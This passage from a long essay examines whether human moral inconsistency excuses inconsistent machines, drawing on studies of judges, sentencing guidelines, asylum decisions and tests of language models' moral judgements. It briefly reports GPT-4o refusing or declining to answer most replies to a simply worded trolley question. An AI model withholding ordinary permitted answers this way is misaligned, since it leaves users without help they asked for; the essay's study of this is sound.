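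Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never got tired could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting long cases just before a break will put off more of the favourable ones. With five minutes left in a simulated session, she could fit in 12% of the favourable cases but 46% of the unfavourable ones. The last rulings before a break were therefore mostly refusals, although she decided every case on its merits. The simulation assumes that she can roughly guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew no details of upcoming cases, but they might have been able to guess from the thickness of the file.

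Two of the original researchers have since collected more data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 parole rulings from the same setting and found a weaker effect, with the success rate falling from about 60% to about 30%. They concluded that the presence of lawyers did not explain the effect, and found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length.

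Meier and colleagues also tried to measure how arbitrary refusals of parole affect prisoners. About 42% of the prisoners they studied later returned to prison. They estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of returning by 0.6 points. If they are right, a judge who refuses parole because it is nearly lunchtime keeps the prisoner in prison longer and makes a later return more likely, and may also harm the victims of later crimes. But this estimate also depends on the order of the cases. If weaker candidates came last, more of them would be refused parole and more would return to prison, even if the refusals did not affect their later behavior. Meier and colleagues reply that hidden differences between early and late cases would have to be much larger than the measured ones to explain the result.

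Some similar findings have not held up well. Chatziathanasiou describes two studies. One linked hot weather to fewer favourable asylum decisions, but the legal scholar Holger Spamann failed to replicate this result with a larger sample. The other linked the lost hour of sleep when the clocks go forward to longer prison sentences, but the effect disappeared when Spamann included cases in which the offender received no prison sentence.

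Chatziathanasiou is particularly concerned that writers on AI and law cite hungry judges to make automated decisions look good by comparison. The parole study would be equally weak support for letting machines be inconsistent because judges are. Even if the original effect were fully real, it would be a case of verdict inconsistency, because a judge who refuses parole when refusing is less work hasn't changed their theory of punishment.

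### How much changing principles contributes

Sentencing is a promising place to look for moral frameworks, because the usual reasons for punishment correspond to them fairly well. A judge who wants to deter other offenders or reform the one being sentenced is thinking about consequences, while one who wants to give the offender what he deserves is closer to deontology.

Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that judges' differing philosophies had been the main source of unwarranted disparity in federal courts before national guidelines. If so, much of the harm came from moral disagreement. However, in its full report on the 1974 experiment, the Federal Judicial Center noted that judges disagreed about how to treat some issues in the cases, but that this had no noticeable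 effect on the extent of disparity. Resolving those disagreements therefore held little promise of reducing it.

Both findings could be right if the judges differed mainly in how severe they were overall. But severity need not come from a moral framework. Two judges can agree that robbers should get what they deserve, while one thinks they deserve three years and the other six.

Lasting differences between judges suggest that each judge keeps to one philosophy, not that individual judges switch between philosophies. Suppose two asylum judges each spend half their days following a generous approach, granting 70% of claims, and half following a strict one, granting 10%. Over several hundred cases, both will grant about 40%, and a study that compares their grant rates will find no disparity. The immigration judges in *Refugee Roulette* decided an average of about 620 cases each. Random switching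 would mostly cancel out over that many cases, so it can't explain large gaps between judges unless some used the generous approach much more often than others. For the same reason, the study could have missed a great deal of switching.

Clancy and colleagues came closer to measuring it. In 1979, interviewers asked 264 federal judges to sentence 16 hypothetical offenders for bank robbery or fraud. For four randomly chosen cases, each judge also chose a goal for the sentence: deterring others, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, keeping the offender off the streets, or retribution. A judge who chooses deterrence for a fraud and retribution for a violent robbery may be switching frameworks, perhaps for a good reason. But each judge saw each case only once, so the survey couldn't show whether a judge would choose the same goal for the same offender a month later.

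### Harm from enforced uniformity

An obvious remedy for disparity is to make every official follow the same rules, and the American federal courts tried it. Under the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a commission wrote guidelines that set a range of sentences based on the offence and the offender's criminal record. Judges could depart from the range only for limited reasons. They had to state those reasons on the record, and a higher court could review them. The guidelines were mandatory until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

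Hofer and colleagues studied the effect of the guidelines in courthouses that assign cases to judges at random. These judges should have similar caseloads, so their average sentences should be similar. Under the guidelines, the differences between these averages shrank, which Hofer and colleagues describe as part of a "modest but meaningful" success. But some types of case showed no improvement, and some regional differences grew, particularly in drug trafficking cases.

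The gap in average sentence length between white offenders and African-American and Hispanic offenders also grew. According to Hofer and colleagues, most studies find little or no effect of race once they account for legally relevant factors, such as the seriousness of the crime. But the guidelines greatly changed the weight of some of those factors, including drug quantity. If a factor is more common in one group's cases, giving it more weight will lengthen that group's sentences even when every judge applies the rule impartially.

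People still disagree about whether mandatory rules reduced or increased racial disparity. In a 2017 report, the Sentencing Commission suggested that judges' greater discretion after *Booker* had increased this disparity. The Federal Defenders, who represent defendants and so are not a neutral source, replied in *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) that the analysis was flawed and that a return to mandatory sentencing would increase racial injustice.

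Uniform rules can also be unfair by treating different cases alike. Hofer and colleagues mention offenders who care for young children. Many people think such an offender should sometimes avoid prison, while a childless offender who committed the same crime may resent the leniency. A rule that makes no exception for caregivers avoids that resentment but harms the caregiver's family.

Making the same mistake in every case can even be worse than making different mistakes. Suppose an offence deserves three years in prison, and five judges give sentences of two, three, four, five and six years. Their sentences are wrong by 1.4 years on average. A mandatory sentence of four years would reduce the average error to one year, but a mandatory sentence of five years would increase it to two. Both rules would eliminate disparity, but the five-year rule would leave offenders worse off on average than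 the inconsistent judges did.

Similar worries apply to asylum. Quotas for asylum officials could make their grant rates match without ensuring that the right people got asylum. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues instead proposed better training and more effective, independent appeals. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who wrote an article on the study's policy implications, also cautioned against drastic responses, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

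### What makes private inconsistency tolerable

Most people put up with some inconsistency from friends, parents and doctors, partly because it affects few people at a time and can often be corrected. If the clinician who ranks patients by a different criterion on Tuesday realises her mistake that evening, she can apologise to Carla and may be able to treat her on Wednesday. But a judge can't give back two years that someone has spent in prison because of an inconsistent sentence.

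Even a small lapse can do lasting damage to trust. *The High Cost of Being a Moral Chameleon* (Hofmann, 2005) describes a nurse whose mother was in a coma after a brain haemorrhage. Two days after her mother opened her eyes, the nurse got a call from a social worker, who had never contacted her before, saying that her mother could move to a nursing facility that day. The nurse was furious, and said she now laughed at the hospital's mission statement. Hofmann comments that one call destroyed the goodwill built by three weeks of excellent care.

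Hofmann uses "moral chameleons" to mean people who ignore their ethical compasses and take the path of least resistance. They fail to act on their principles, which is different from switching frameworks, and a single anecdote can't establish how often this loses a hospital its patients' trust. But the nurse accepted that her mother needed to go to another facility, and that better moral reasoning by the staff might have led to the same outcome. She objected that nobody had weighed the decision or considered how to approach her. Patients, including those who got the treatment, might feel much the same if they discovered that their clinician's criteria changed with the day of the week. If the clinician can explain the inconsistency, doing so and apologizing might repair some of the damage.

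Appeals and second opinions offer more protection, but only to people who can use them. A patient who distrusts one doctor may be able to see another, and an insurance customer can get another quote. An asylum seeker can't choose her judge, and although she can appeal, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found disparities among the officials who hear appeals too. Colleagues are no safeguard if the person in charge can ignore them. The Israeli parole judges sat with experts in fields such as criminology and social work, but each judge could decide without consulting them.

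One benefit of differences between officials is that a single official's bad principle doesn't affect everyone. This doesn't help an applicant whom a harsh judge refuses, but the next applicant may get a fairer judge. If one national system decides every case, the next applicant loses that chance.

### Where the harmlessness premise holds

The premise that people do no serious harm by switching moral principles from case to case is most plausible for private decisions that affect few people and are easy to correct. It would be false if it covered every kind of inconsistency, because disagreement among judges and among asylum officials puts some people in prison for extra years and probably sends others back to persecution. But none of these studies measured how much harm switching does. Defenders of inconsistent machines therefore can't cite the records as proof that switching is harmless,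 nor can critics attribute the disparities to it.

A better study would give judges the same cases twice, several months apart, and ask them the goal of each sentence both times. If a judge changed 20 sentences out of 100 and gave a new goal for only 5 of those 20, switching goals could explain at most a quarter of the changes, if she reported her goals accurately. She might not, since people sometimes choose a principle to suit a verdict they already favour. The researchers would also need to check whether she changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning more about what prison does to offenders, and whether the new sentences were worse than the old ones.

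## Whether machines should meet a higher standard: arguments and surveys

The argument from human inconsistency also needs its third premise, that machines need not meet a moral standard that people do not meet. Even people who work on moral machines disagree about this. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to a paper that questioned the reasons for building such machines. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson write that the public will trust machines only if they are transparent and consistent, and that their own method "does not permit inconsistency". Erica Neely doubts that a moral theory has to be perfectly consistent to be trustworthy. People trust each other because of what they do most of the time, and Neely suspects that designers should aim for the same in machines.

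The Andersons start with cases where applied ethicists agree on the right action. They identify the morally relevant features of each case, and a program learns a principle that accounts for the ethicists' verdicts, resolving any contradictions as it learns. Suppose a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for his autonomy favours bringing it, and the duty to prevent harm counts against it. If his doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot contacts her instead of bringing the wine. The robot weighs the same duties every time, as a follower of Ross would, so it wouldn't decide the same kind of case differently from one day to the next.

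The Andersons think machines could behave more ethically than most people, and even serve as role models. But they would not let a machine act autonomously in a field where there is no consensus about how it should behave. Meeting that condition takes more than consistency. Reasonable people disagree about whether benefit or waiting time matters more, so the national ranking system might have to leave some of its decisions to clinicians. Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that people make moral decisions amid disagreement all the time, and that a self-driving car about to crash can't wait for a human to decide. A ranking system usually can wait, but patients gain nothing if it returns a hard case to a clinician whose decisions depend on the day of the week.

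### Control over the design

Designers can change a machine in ways that nobody can change a person. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that this control makes people more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for other people's, so they should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default. The paper discusses the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people on a Boeing 737 Max. The software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor malfunctioned. A pilot can misread an instrument too, but a designer who had anticipated the sensor's failure could have made the software more robust before anyone flew the plane.

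The designers of the ranking system could look for faults in a similar way, by entering the same thousand patients twice, once with Monday's date and once with Tuesday's, and checking whether the order changed. Psychologists run similar tests on people, but a hospital that discovered the clinician's habit could only train her, supervise her or give her a checklist.

This control has limits. Designers can delete a weekday clause they wrote into the software, but they may not know where to look if the system learned its behavior from data. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe an image-recognition network that could rely on a complicated combination of pixel values with no meaning that anyone can put into words. The designers of such a network still choose whether to release it, even though they don't choose its individual verdicts, and that seems enough to make them responsible for faults they could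 have found by testing.

A machine that is easy to improve may also be easy to corrupt. Alan Winfield, a contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which changing less than one line of code made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive. He thinks that moral machines, if they ever become practical, should pass tougher tests than other robots before anyone certifies them as safe.

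Günther and Kasirzadeh write about transparency, but their point about control applies at least as well to consistency. It supports a duty to find and remove arbitrary behaviour, but not a ban on using more than one criterion, because designers who build in the two-step rule are using their control well.

### Excuses that machines lack

A tired clinician who forgets the criterion they applied on Monday has an excuse that a system with complete records lacks. Self-interest is another human failing that designers might leave out. The Andersons think evolution has disposed people to favour themselves and their own group, often at the expense of ethics. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the same paper, thinks people are hardwired for both egocentric bias and impartial morality, and that machines should be hardwired only for impartial morality.

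But self-interest is rarely an excuse. If the clinician moves a friend up the list, her motive explains what she did without making it more forgivable. Self-interest matters more for what it permits. Most people think she may go home at six, even if she could help another patient by staying until midnight, because she has a life of her own. A ranking system has no such life, so its designers can reasonably expect it to check every record every time. However, the clinician's permission to go home never allowed her to judge Carla by a different criterion from Ana, so the system's lack of that permission makes no difference to Carla's case.

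Time pressure more clearly supports a higher standard. Formosa and Ryan imagine a human driver and a self-driving car that each have a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the person in the car, and hitting a child. The driver can only act on instinct, while the car's software may have time to weigh moral considerations. It would be unfair to require a considered judgement from the driver, but not from the car.

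Machines can also be biased. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, note that a program for predicting reoffending can inherit prejudice from records of discriminatory policing. They still expect bias to be less of a problem for machines than for people, because people often stay prejudiced despite evidence to the contrary, while a machine's bias usually comes from its data. If they are right, designers have less excuse for not fixing it. But the data can be hard to correct when the only records of crime come from the police whose conduct is in question.

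### Blame, amends and deference

Formosa and Ryan discuss three worries about responsibility. People may blame a robot when they should blame its maker. Nobody may be fully responsible for what a robot does, because it makes some decisions on its own. It is also unclear how anyone could punish a robot. They regard these as practical problems that law and convention can solve. For example, a regulator could make manufacturers liable for what self-driving cars do, or require users to pay for insurance. Dog owners already answer for animals they don't fully control. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that an insurance scheme may not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

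Zerilli and colleagues deny that the difficulty of holding machines to account justifies a higher standard of transparency. In their view, people need the threat of dismissal or prison because their motives can lead them astray, and a machine without such motives doesn't need the threat.

That deals with punishment as an incentive, but Carla also wants someone to admit the mistake and put it right. The clinician might do both. An apology from the ranking system would mean little, but the hospital could apologise on its own behalf and give Carla the next course of treatment. So a machine's inability to make amends is mainly a reason to give the hospital duties, such as keeping records and hearing complaints. If Carla's condition has become untreatable in the meantime, the clinician could still apologise sincerely but couldn't cure her, and so has less of an advantage over the machine than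 it first seemed.

Deference is a more serious concern, because clinicians who consult the system every day may stop checking it. Suppose a clinician makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and her colleagues catch 6 of them, so 4 affect patients. If nobody checks the machine, it can make no more than 4 mistakes in 100 cases if patients are to be equally safe, which is a higher standard of accuracy than the clinician meets.

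Over time, people may also lose the ability to check. Formosa and Ryan call this moral deskilling and recommend caution in fields such as care work. But they think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions so that people could keep making worse ones. People could still practise moral judgement in their relationships, or in simulations where nobody gets hurt. Adam Poulsen is less worried, and compares the fear of deskilling to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful.

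A stricter standard can't solve this problem by itself, and could make it worse. The fewer mistakes the ranking system makes, the less reason clinicians have to look for them, and the less practice they get. Having clinicians rank a sample of patients before they see the system's answer would probably do more to keep them in practice.

### The dispute over transparency

Philosophers have debated double standards for machines most directly when discussing transparency. In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation for its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that people don't meet this standard. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by how well dressed an applicant is. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then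 search for a precedent to support it. Both can give reasons afterwards, but those may not be the reasons behind their decisions, and nobody can identify the real reasons by examining their brains.

Zerilli and colleagues think people and machines should give the same kind of explanation, one that mentions the considerations behind a decision and how much they counted. A driver might learn from an insurer's program that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Carla might likewise learn from the ranking system that she would have come first if she had waited eight months longer. That explanation would be true on Tuesday, but Carla couldn't tell from it that the answer would have been different on Monday. To find that out, she would need to know about Ana, or someone would need to inspect the software.

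Günther and Kasirzadeh defend inspecting algorithms on the grounds that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. We can often examine how an algorithm works but not how a brain does, so this principle requires more transparency from algorithms than from people. Some networks also use features that nobody can translate into ordinary reasons, and then an account of the design may be the only faithful explanation.

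In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill denies that a higher standard for machines is a double standard. Hill argues that human thinking is opaque, but in ways that are stable, similar across people and relatively safe. AI systems vary much more, change quickly, and may develop new forms of racism and new ways of hiding it. Hill would not trust new kinds of humans with our decisions either if they were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems and might be as indifferent to human concerns. The difference in treatment would then depend on what the decision-makers are like rather than on whether they are human.

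This is a good account of when different standards are fair, but Hill may overestimate how uniform people are. Asylum judges, for example, are far from uniform. Hill's test also doesn't always count against machines. A simple program that has ranked patients predictably for ten years might be more stable and uniform than the clinicians it replaced.

Zerilli and colleagues allowed an exception that is important for the same-standard premise. They thought a stricter standard would probably be justified if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would then be little point in using machines that were no better than people. They did not apply this exception to transparency because they knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

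Consistency seems to be a stronger case for the exception. A short program that applies the two-step rule will rank the same patients the same way every time, which few participants in the kidney experiment did. So even these opponents of double standards have a reason to expect more consistency from a machine, at least when designers can easily provide it.

They also hold that a standard should depend on the stakes of a decision, not on who makes it. If so, a human panel ranking patients for the whole country should have to meet the same standard of explanation as software doing the same job. Both could still be held to a higher standard than a single clinician is now.

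### The price of a stricter standard

A standard that keeps a machine out of use leaves the decisions to people, who may make worse ones. Formosa and Ryan consider a proposal to restrict self-driving cars to special zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. The cars would face fewer surprises there, but everyone outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous than the cars.

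The same could happen with patients. Suppose that each year 1,000 pairs of patients are alike in every relevant way. Clinicians treat 140 of the pairs inconsistently, and the ranking system would treat 20 of them inconsistently. If the ministry spends three years perfecting the system before using it, patients suffer 360 more inconsistent decisions than they would have with the imperfect version. After that, the perfect version prevents 20 more inconsistent decisions a year than the imperfect one would, so it takes 18 years to make up for the delay.

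With these invented figures, early release is better because the system starts out much better than the clinicians. If it began with 130 inconsistent decisions, the delay would lead to only 30 more, and the perfect version would make up for them in less than three months. The ministry might also be able to use the system while improving it. The calculation assumes that every inconsistent decision does equal harm, which may be false if the machine's mistakes affect the same group of patients every time.

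This objection does little to support the view that inconsistency in machines is acceptable because people are inconsistent too. Its case for an inconsistent machine is that the machine does better than people overall, and each remaining inconsistency counts against the machine. A ministry that accepted the objection would still have a reason to fix the system as soon as it could.

Another objection is that a standard can't guide anyone if nobody can meet it. Parthemore and Whitby, in *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking “natural” ethics*, make this point about attempts to write rules for robots that cover every circumstance. They argue that even people can't meet the standard such rules set, and that machines should have to meet "no higher a standard than what human beings can achieve".

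That sounds like the same-standard premise, but Parthemore and Whitby conclude nearly the opposite, that people should also hold themselves to the high standards they set for machines. They think people have been too quick to excuse themselves and each other. For example, people tend to forgive a failure to save someone more readily than a killing, even when the cases are otherwise alike. People also justify bad acts as the lesser of two evils, though few would accept that defence from a machine. Parthemore and Whitby hold that a right act needs the right motives, means and consequences all at once.

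The two parts of their position are consistent because people can achieve more than they usually do. The clinician could keep to one criterion, so if the standard is what people can do, her habit excuses neither her nor the machine. Parthemore and Whitby also expect that everyone will make mistakes, and suggest that taking responsibility for them may matter more than being sure of having avoided them.

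Whether consistency is attainable depends on how much we demand. Nobody has a complete moral theory that gives acceptable answers in every case, and Neely points out that ethicists would have stopped arguing if they had one. It would be pointless to hold back the ranking system until someone finds one, but its designers can make it treat Carla as it treated Ana without settling every question in ethics.

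### Reasonable inconsistency

In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stenseke and colleagues argue that consistency is desirable in machines but that other considerations can outweigh it. They propose that language models be "reasonably" inconsistent, departing from consistency only for reasons that are recognisable and transparent.

A machine could meet both conditions by drawing lots. Suppose two patients are alike in every relevant way and there is only enough treatment for one. A ranking system that draws lots will favour one of them even though no difference between them justifies the choice. The next week, it may draw lots between two more patients with the same figures and favour the one in the other position on the list. These are opposite verdicts on like cases, but each patient had an equal chance, and the hospital can announce the lottery in advance.

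Part of the disagreement about consistency is only about words. A system that follows the two-step rule ranks patients by benefit in one case and by waiting time in another. One person might call this justified inconsistency and another might call it consistent use of a single rule, even if they agree about how the system should rank every patient.

The disagreement affects how researchers test machines. *TrolleyBench*, a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, reports that several models were only moderately consistent in their ethical judgments, short of what is required. Nokhiz and colleagues go further and treat internal coherence as a prerequisite for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Stenseke and colleagues think recent benchmarks are misguided and may be counterproductive because they treat consistency as always good. Training a model to score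 highly might remove its justified exceptions along with its arbitrary ones. Stenseke and colleagues favour methods that allow for multiple values and examine how a model reaches its answers, and they outline a benchmark that would accept legitimate inconsistency.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Nokhiz and colleagues look for contradictions while holding both the situation and the moral framework fixed, so few contextual reasons could justify a different answer. A model that contradicts itself under those conditions would probably also fail the test of reasonable inconsistency.

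People usually fall short of this test. In the experiment that repeated six dilemmas a week later, most of the reversals came from people who reported no change of mind. Judges have to explain their decisions, but their explanations may conceal the real reasons, and most people never have to explain why they judged one case differently from another. The proposal therefore allows machines to be inconsistent without relying on the same-standard premise. Each departure has to be justified by its own reasons, and human habits don't count as a reason.

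It is harder to say what would make a reason transparent. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust and people's ability to challenge decisions depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. Such explanations would suit many patients, who want to know why the hospital put someone else first, not how the software works. But they may not expose arbitrary switching. The system could tell Ben that Ana had more to gain, and tell Carla the next day that Dev had waited longer. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone. To justify the inconsistency, the system would have to explain why benefit decided one case and waiting time the other, and an auditor would have to check that it gave the same explanation for other pairs.

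### What people expect of machines

Experiments suggest that the public holds people and machines to different moral standards. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 participants. People expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more for failing to do so.

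*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports three further studies using a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting kills one person to save them. Participants blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but the reverse was true for a human. A robot that did nothing, as a human would to get less blame, would therefore be blamed more than if it had acted.

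This shows a different standard, not necessarily a higher one. A deontologist who thinks it is wrong to kill the one person would say participants expected the robot to behave worse. Participants also seem to have pictured a mechanical robot, so they might expect something different from a machine that looked more human. It is hard to see why a robot's appearance should change what it owes to the people in danger.

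Many people would prefer that machines not make moral decisions at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported this aversion across nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. It arose partly because participants thought machines could not fully think or feel, and it persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray also tested ways to reduce the aversion, including limiting the machine to giving advice. Some showed promise, but the aversion was difficult to eliminate.

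Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, ran four studies of trust in moral advisers with 2,604 participants. People trusted artificial advisers less than human ones, and they were especially wary of advisers of either kind who reasoned in a utilitarian way. Even those who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human adviser. Together with the robot experiments, this suggests that people may expect machines to be utilitarian without wanting to take moral advice from them.

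It also complicates the worry about deference. People who distrust a moral adviser in an experiment may not defer to it, but a clinician who has used a ranking system for years without trouble may. What people say about an unfamiliar machine may be a poor guide to how they will treat it once they are used to it.

The public seems to want a higher standard for self-driving cars, at least for safety. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan reported three studies with 4,566 participants. People were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high, possibly unrealistic, safety standards. The researchers attributed this to distrust of algorithms and to people's tendency to think they drive better than average.

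Because of the second cause, a sincere demand can rest on a mistake. Suppose an average driver has a 5% chance of a crash each year and a self-driving car has a 4% chance. A driver who thinks her own chance is 3% will refuse the car. If she is actually average, she has chosen the greater risk. Her demand for a safer car would be reasonable if she were right about her driving, but the survey can't show that she is.

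Demands for transparency may involve a similar mistake. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this happens because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, telling people how little they know about a judge's thinking might lead them to demand more transparency from judges, less from algorithms, or both, but the experiments don't settle which response would be right.

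Public expectations are still relevant. Scheutz and Malle, writing about robots that could take or save lives, suggest that results like these can inform moral and legal requirements, so that people find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible. Acceptance matters in practice because a safe car can't prevent crashes if nobody will ride in it. But an action that most people accept can still wrong the person it sacrifices, and she could reasonably ask for a better justification than survey results.

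These experiments also measured blame, trust and demands for safety or transparency, but did not test whether people would accept a machine judging one patient by benefit and the next by waiting time. A useful survey would present the cases of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev and measure whether people objected more when a machine made the two decisions than when a clinician did. If they objected equally, they would be holding both to the same standard, which neither had met.

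Expectations can create a moral claim when someone has deliberately encouraged them. If the ministry announces that hospitals will follow the two-step rule, a patient might turn down a place in a drug trial because she expects to reach the top of the list soon. Changing the criterion without warning would wrong her, even if the new one was just as good. But her claim comes from the announcement, so she would have the same claim against a human clinician who had told her this.

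## Tests of language models: how consistent their moral judgements are

People's inconsistency can excuse a machine's only if the two are alike. If a clinician and a language model both waver over patients who are nearly tied, a defender of the model can at least cite the clinician. But that comparison doesn't excuse the model if it also changes its answer because of a detail in the question that the clinician would ignore. Researchers can easily check language models for this, because they can put the same case to a model thousands of times and change one thing at a time.

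### The same questions for models and people

In an early comparison, language models were more consistent than people. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, on more than 300 topics, and put some of the same questions to 165 people. They reworded each question, and also asked several questions about the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. They scored inconsistency on a scale where 0 means that all the answers agreed and about 0.46 is the maximum for yes-or-no answers. Across questions on the same topic, people averaged 0.29 and the larger of two Llama 3 models averaged 0.19. Like the people, Llama 3 was more consistent on some topics than on others. Its answers hardly varied on women's rights, but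 their inconsistency was close to the maximum on euthanasia.

The scale probably overstates how consistent the models are compared with people. Moore and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each answer, whereas a person had to pick one. A model that moves from 55% "yes" to 45% "yes" has barely changed on this scale, but an equally undecided person who says yes and then no counts as having changed completely. Some of the disagreement may also be reasonable, since someone can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

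A later comparison found the models less consistent than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models for advice on realistic moral dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compares GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which date from 2023 and 2024, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Compared with people, the models had a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. A second study, with 490 people, found that every model except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no", even when rewording the question made "no" mean the opposite. People did not share this second bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

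Suppose a hospital asks such a model whether Ben should keep his place on the waiting list, and it answers no. If the hospital had asked whether Ben should lose his place, the model might also have answered no, and Ben would have stayed on the list. Human inconsistency can't excuse this, because the people in the study didn't answer that way. People do show omission bias, but the models showed more of it, so the comparison with people excuses only part of the models' bias.

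Omission bias isn't always a failing, either. Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they can apply this view consistently. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, made that defence harder by asking about each case twice. In one version, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if you ask him to. In the other, he is about to do so and will stop only if you tell him to. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Those answers can't both come from a view about what is best for the deer, though they aren't strictly contradictory, since a person might defend both by saying that the decision belongs to the friend.

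Lee and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 to 2026 on 218 such pairs. Gemma 3 12B chose inaction both times in 55% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 6%. Larger models chose inaction both times less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act both times in 23% of the pairs, more than any other model, so it was not the most consistent model despite its low omission bias.

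These rates are for unusually hard cases. The researchers chose them by having a language model play five kinds of moral philosopher and keeping the cases where the five disagreed about what should happen. The models' average rate was 30% on this set and 17% on a random sample of all the cases. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the average rate, while asking it to argue against its first answer increased it.

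In a third comparison, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, and the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge by changing its instructions, but failed.

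If sympathy is legally irrelevant, GPT-4o treated like cases alike, unlike the judges. But the judges' responses could show either fallibility or wisdom, as a Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* pointed out. If they showed wisdom, GPT-4o missed something that mattered. The result for the judges is also fairly uncertain, because the study had 31 judges and four versions of the appeal.

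### Wording and presentation

Sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's judgements, but that doesn't mean they were consistent in general. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o did. That looked like a difference in moral theory. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o3, all from 2024 or 2025, and then tried other wordings.

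| Question about the trolley | GPT-4o's "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| "Should I pull the lever?", with the problem only named | 14% |
| The same question, with the problem described in full | 100% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies to the first wording. It had seemed less utilitarian mainly because it often declined to advise, not because it applied a rule against killing. The difference in meaning between "should" and "permissible" doesn't seem to explain the result, because GPT-4o also said yes every time to "should" when the question described the problem in full. That difference could have mattered because a deontologist may think that people are allowed to pull the lever but don't have to.

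GPT-4o almost never answered yes to pushing someone off the footbridge, however the question was worded. As with people, the doctrine of double effect could explain why its answers to the two problems differed. So neither that difference nor the effect of wording shows that GPT-4o switched moral frameworks.

Himmelreich also came across an unplanned change in GPT-4o's answers. On 5 March, the model answered yes to the first wording 30% of the time, but nine days later the same version answered yes to the same wording 14% of the time. OpenAI may have changed the safety filters, but Himmelreich could not confirm this. Of all the test results, this is the closest to the clinician's weekday habit, because the answers changed with the date although the case was the same.

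Small changes in wording matter less in everyday cases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Each could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or give no verdict. The researchers had a fifth model rewrite the posts in eleven ways, and collected 129,156 judgements. They also varied the instructions for a smaller set of posts.

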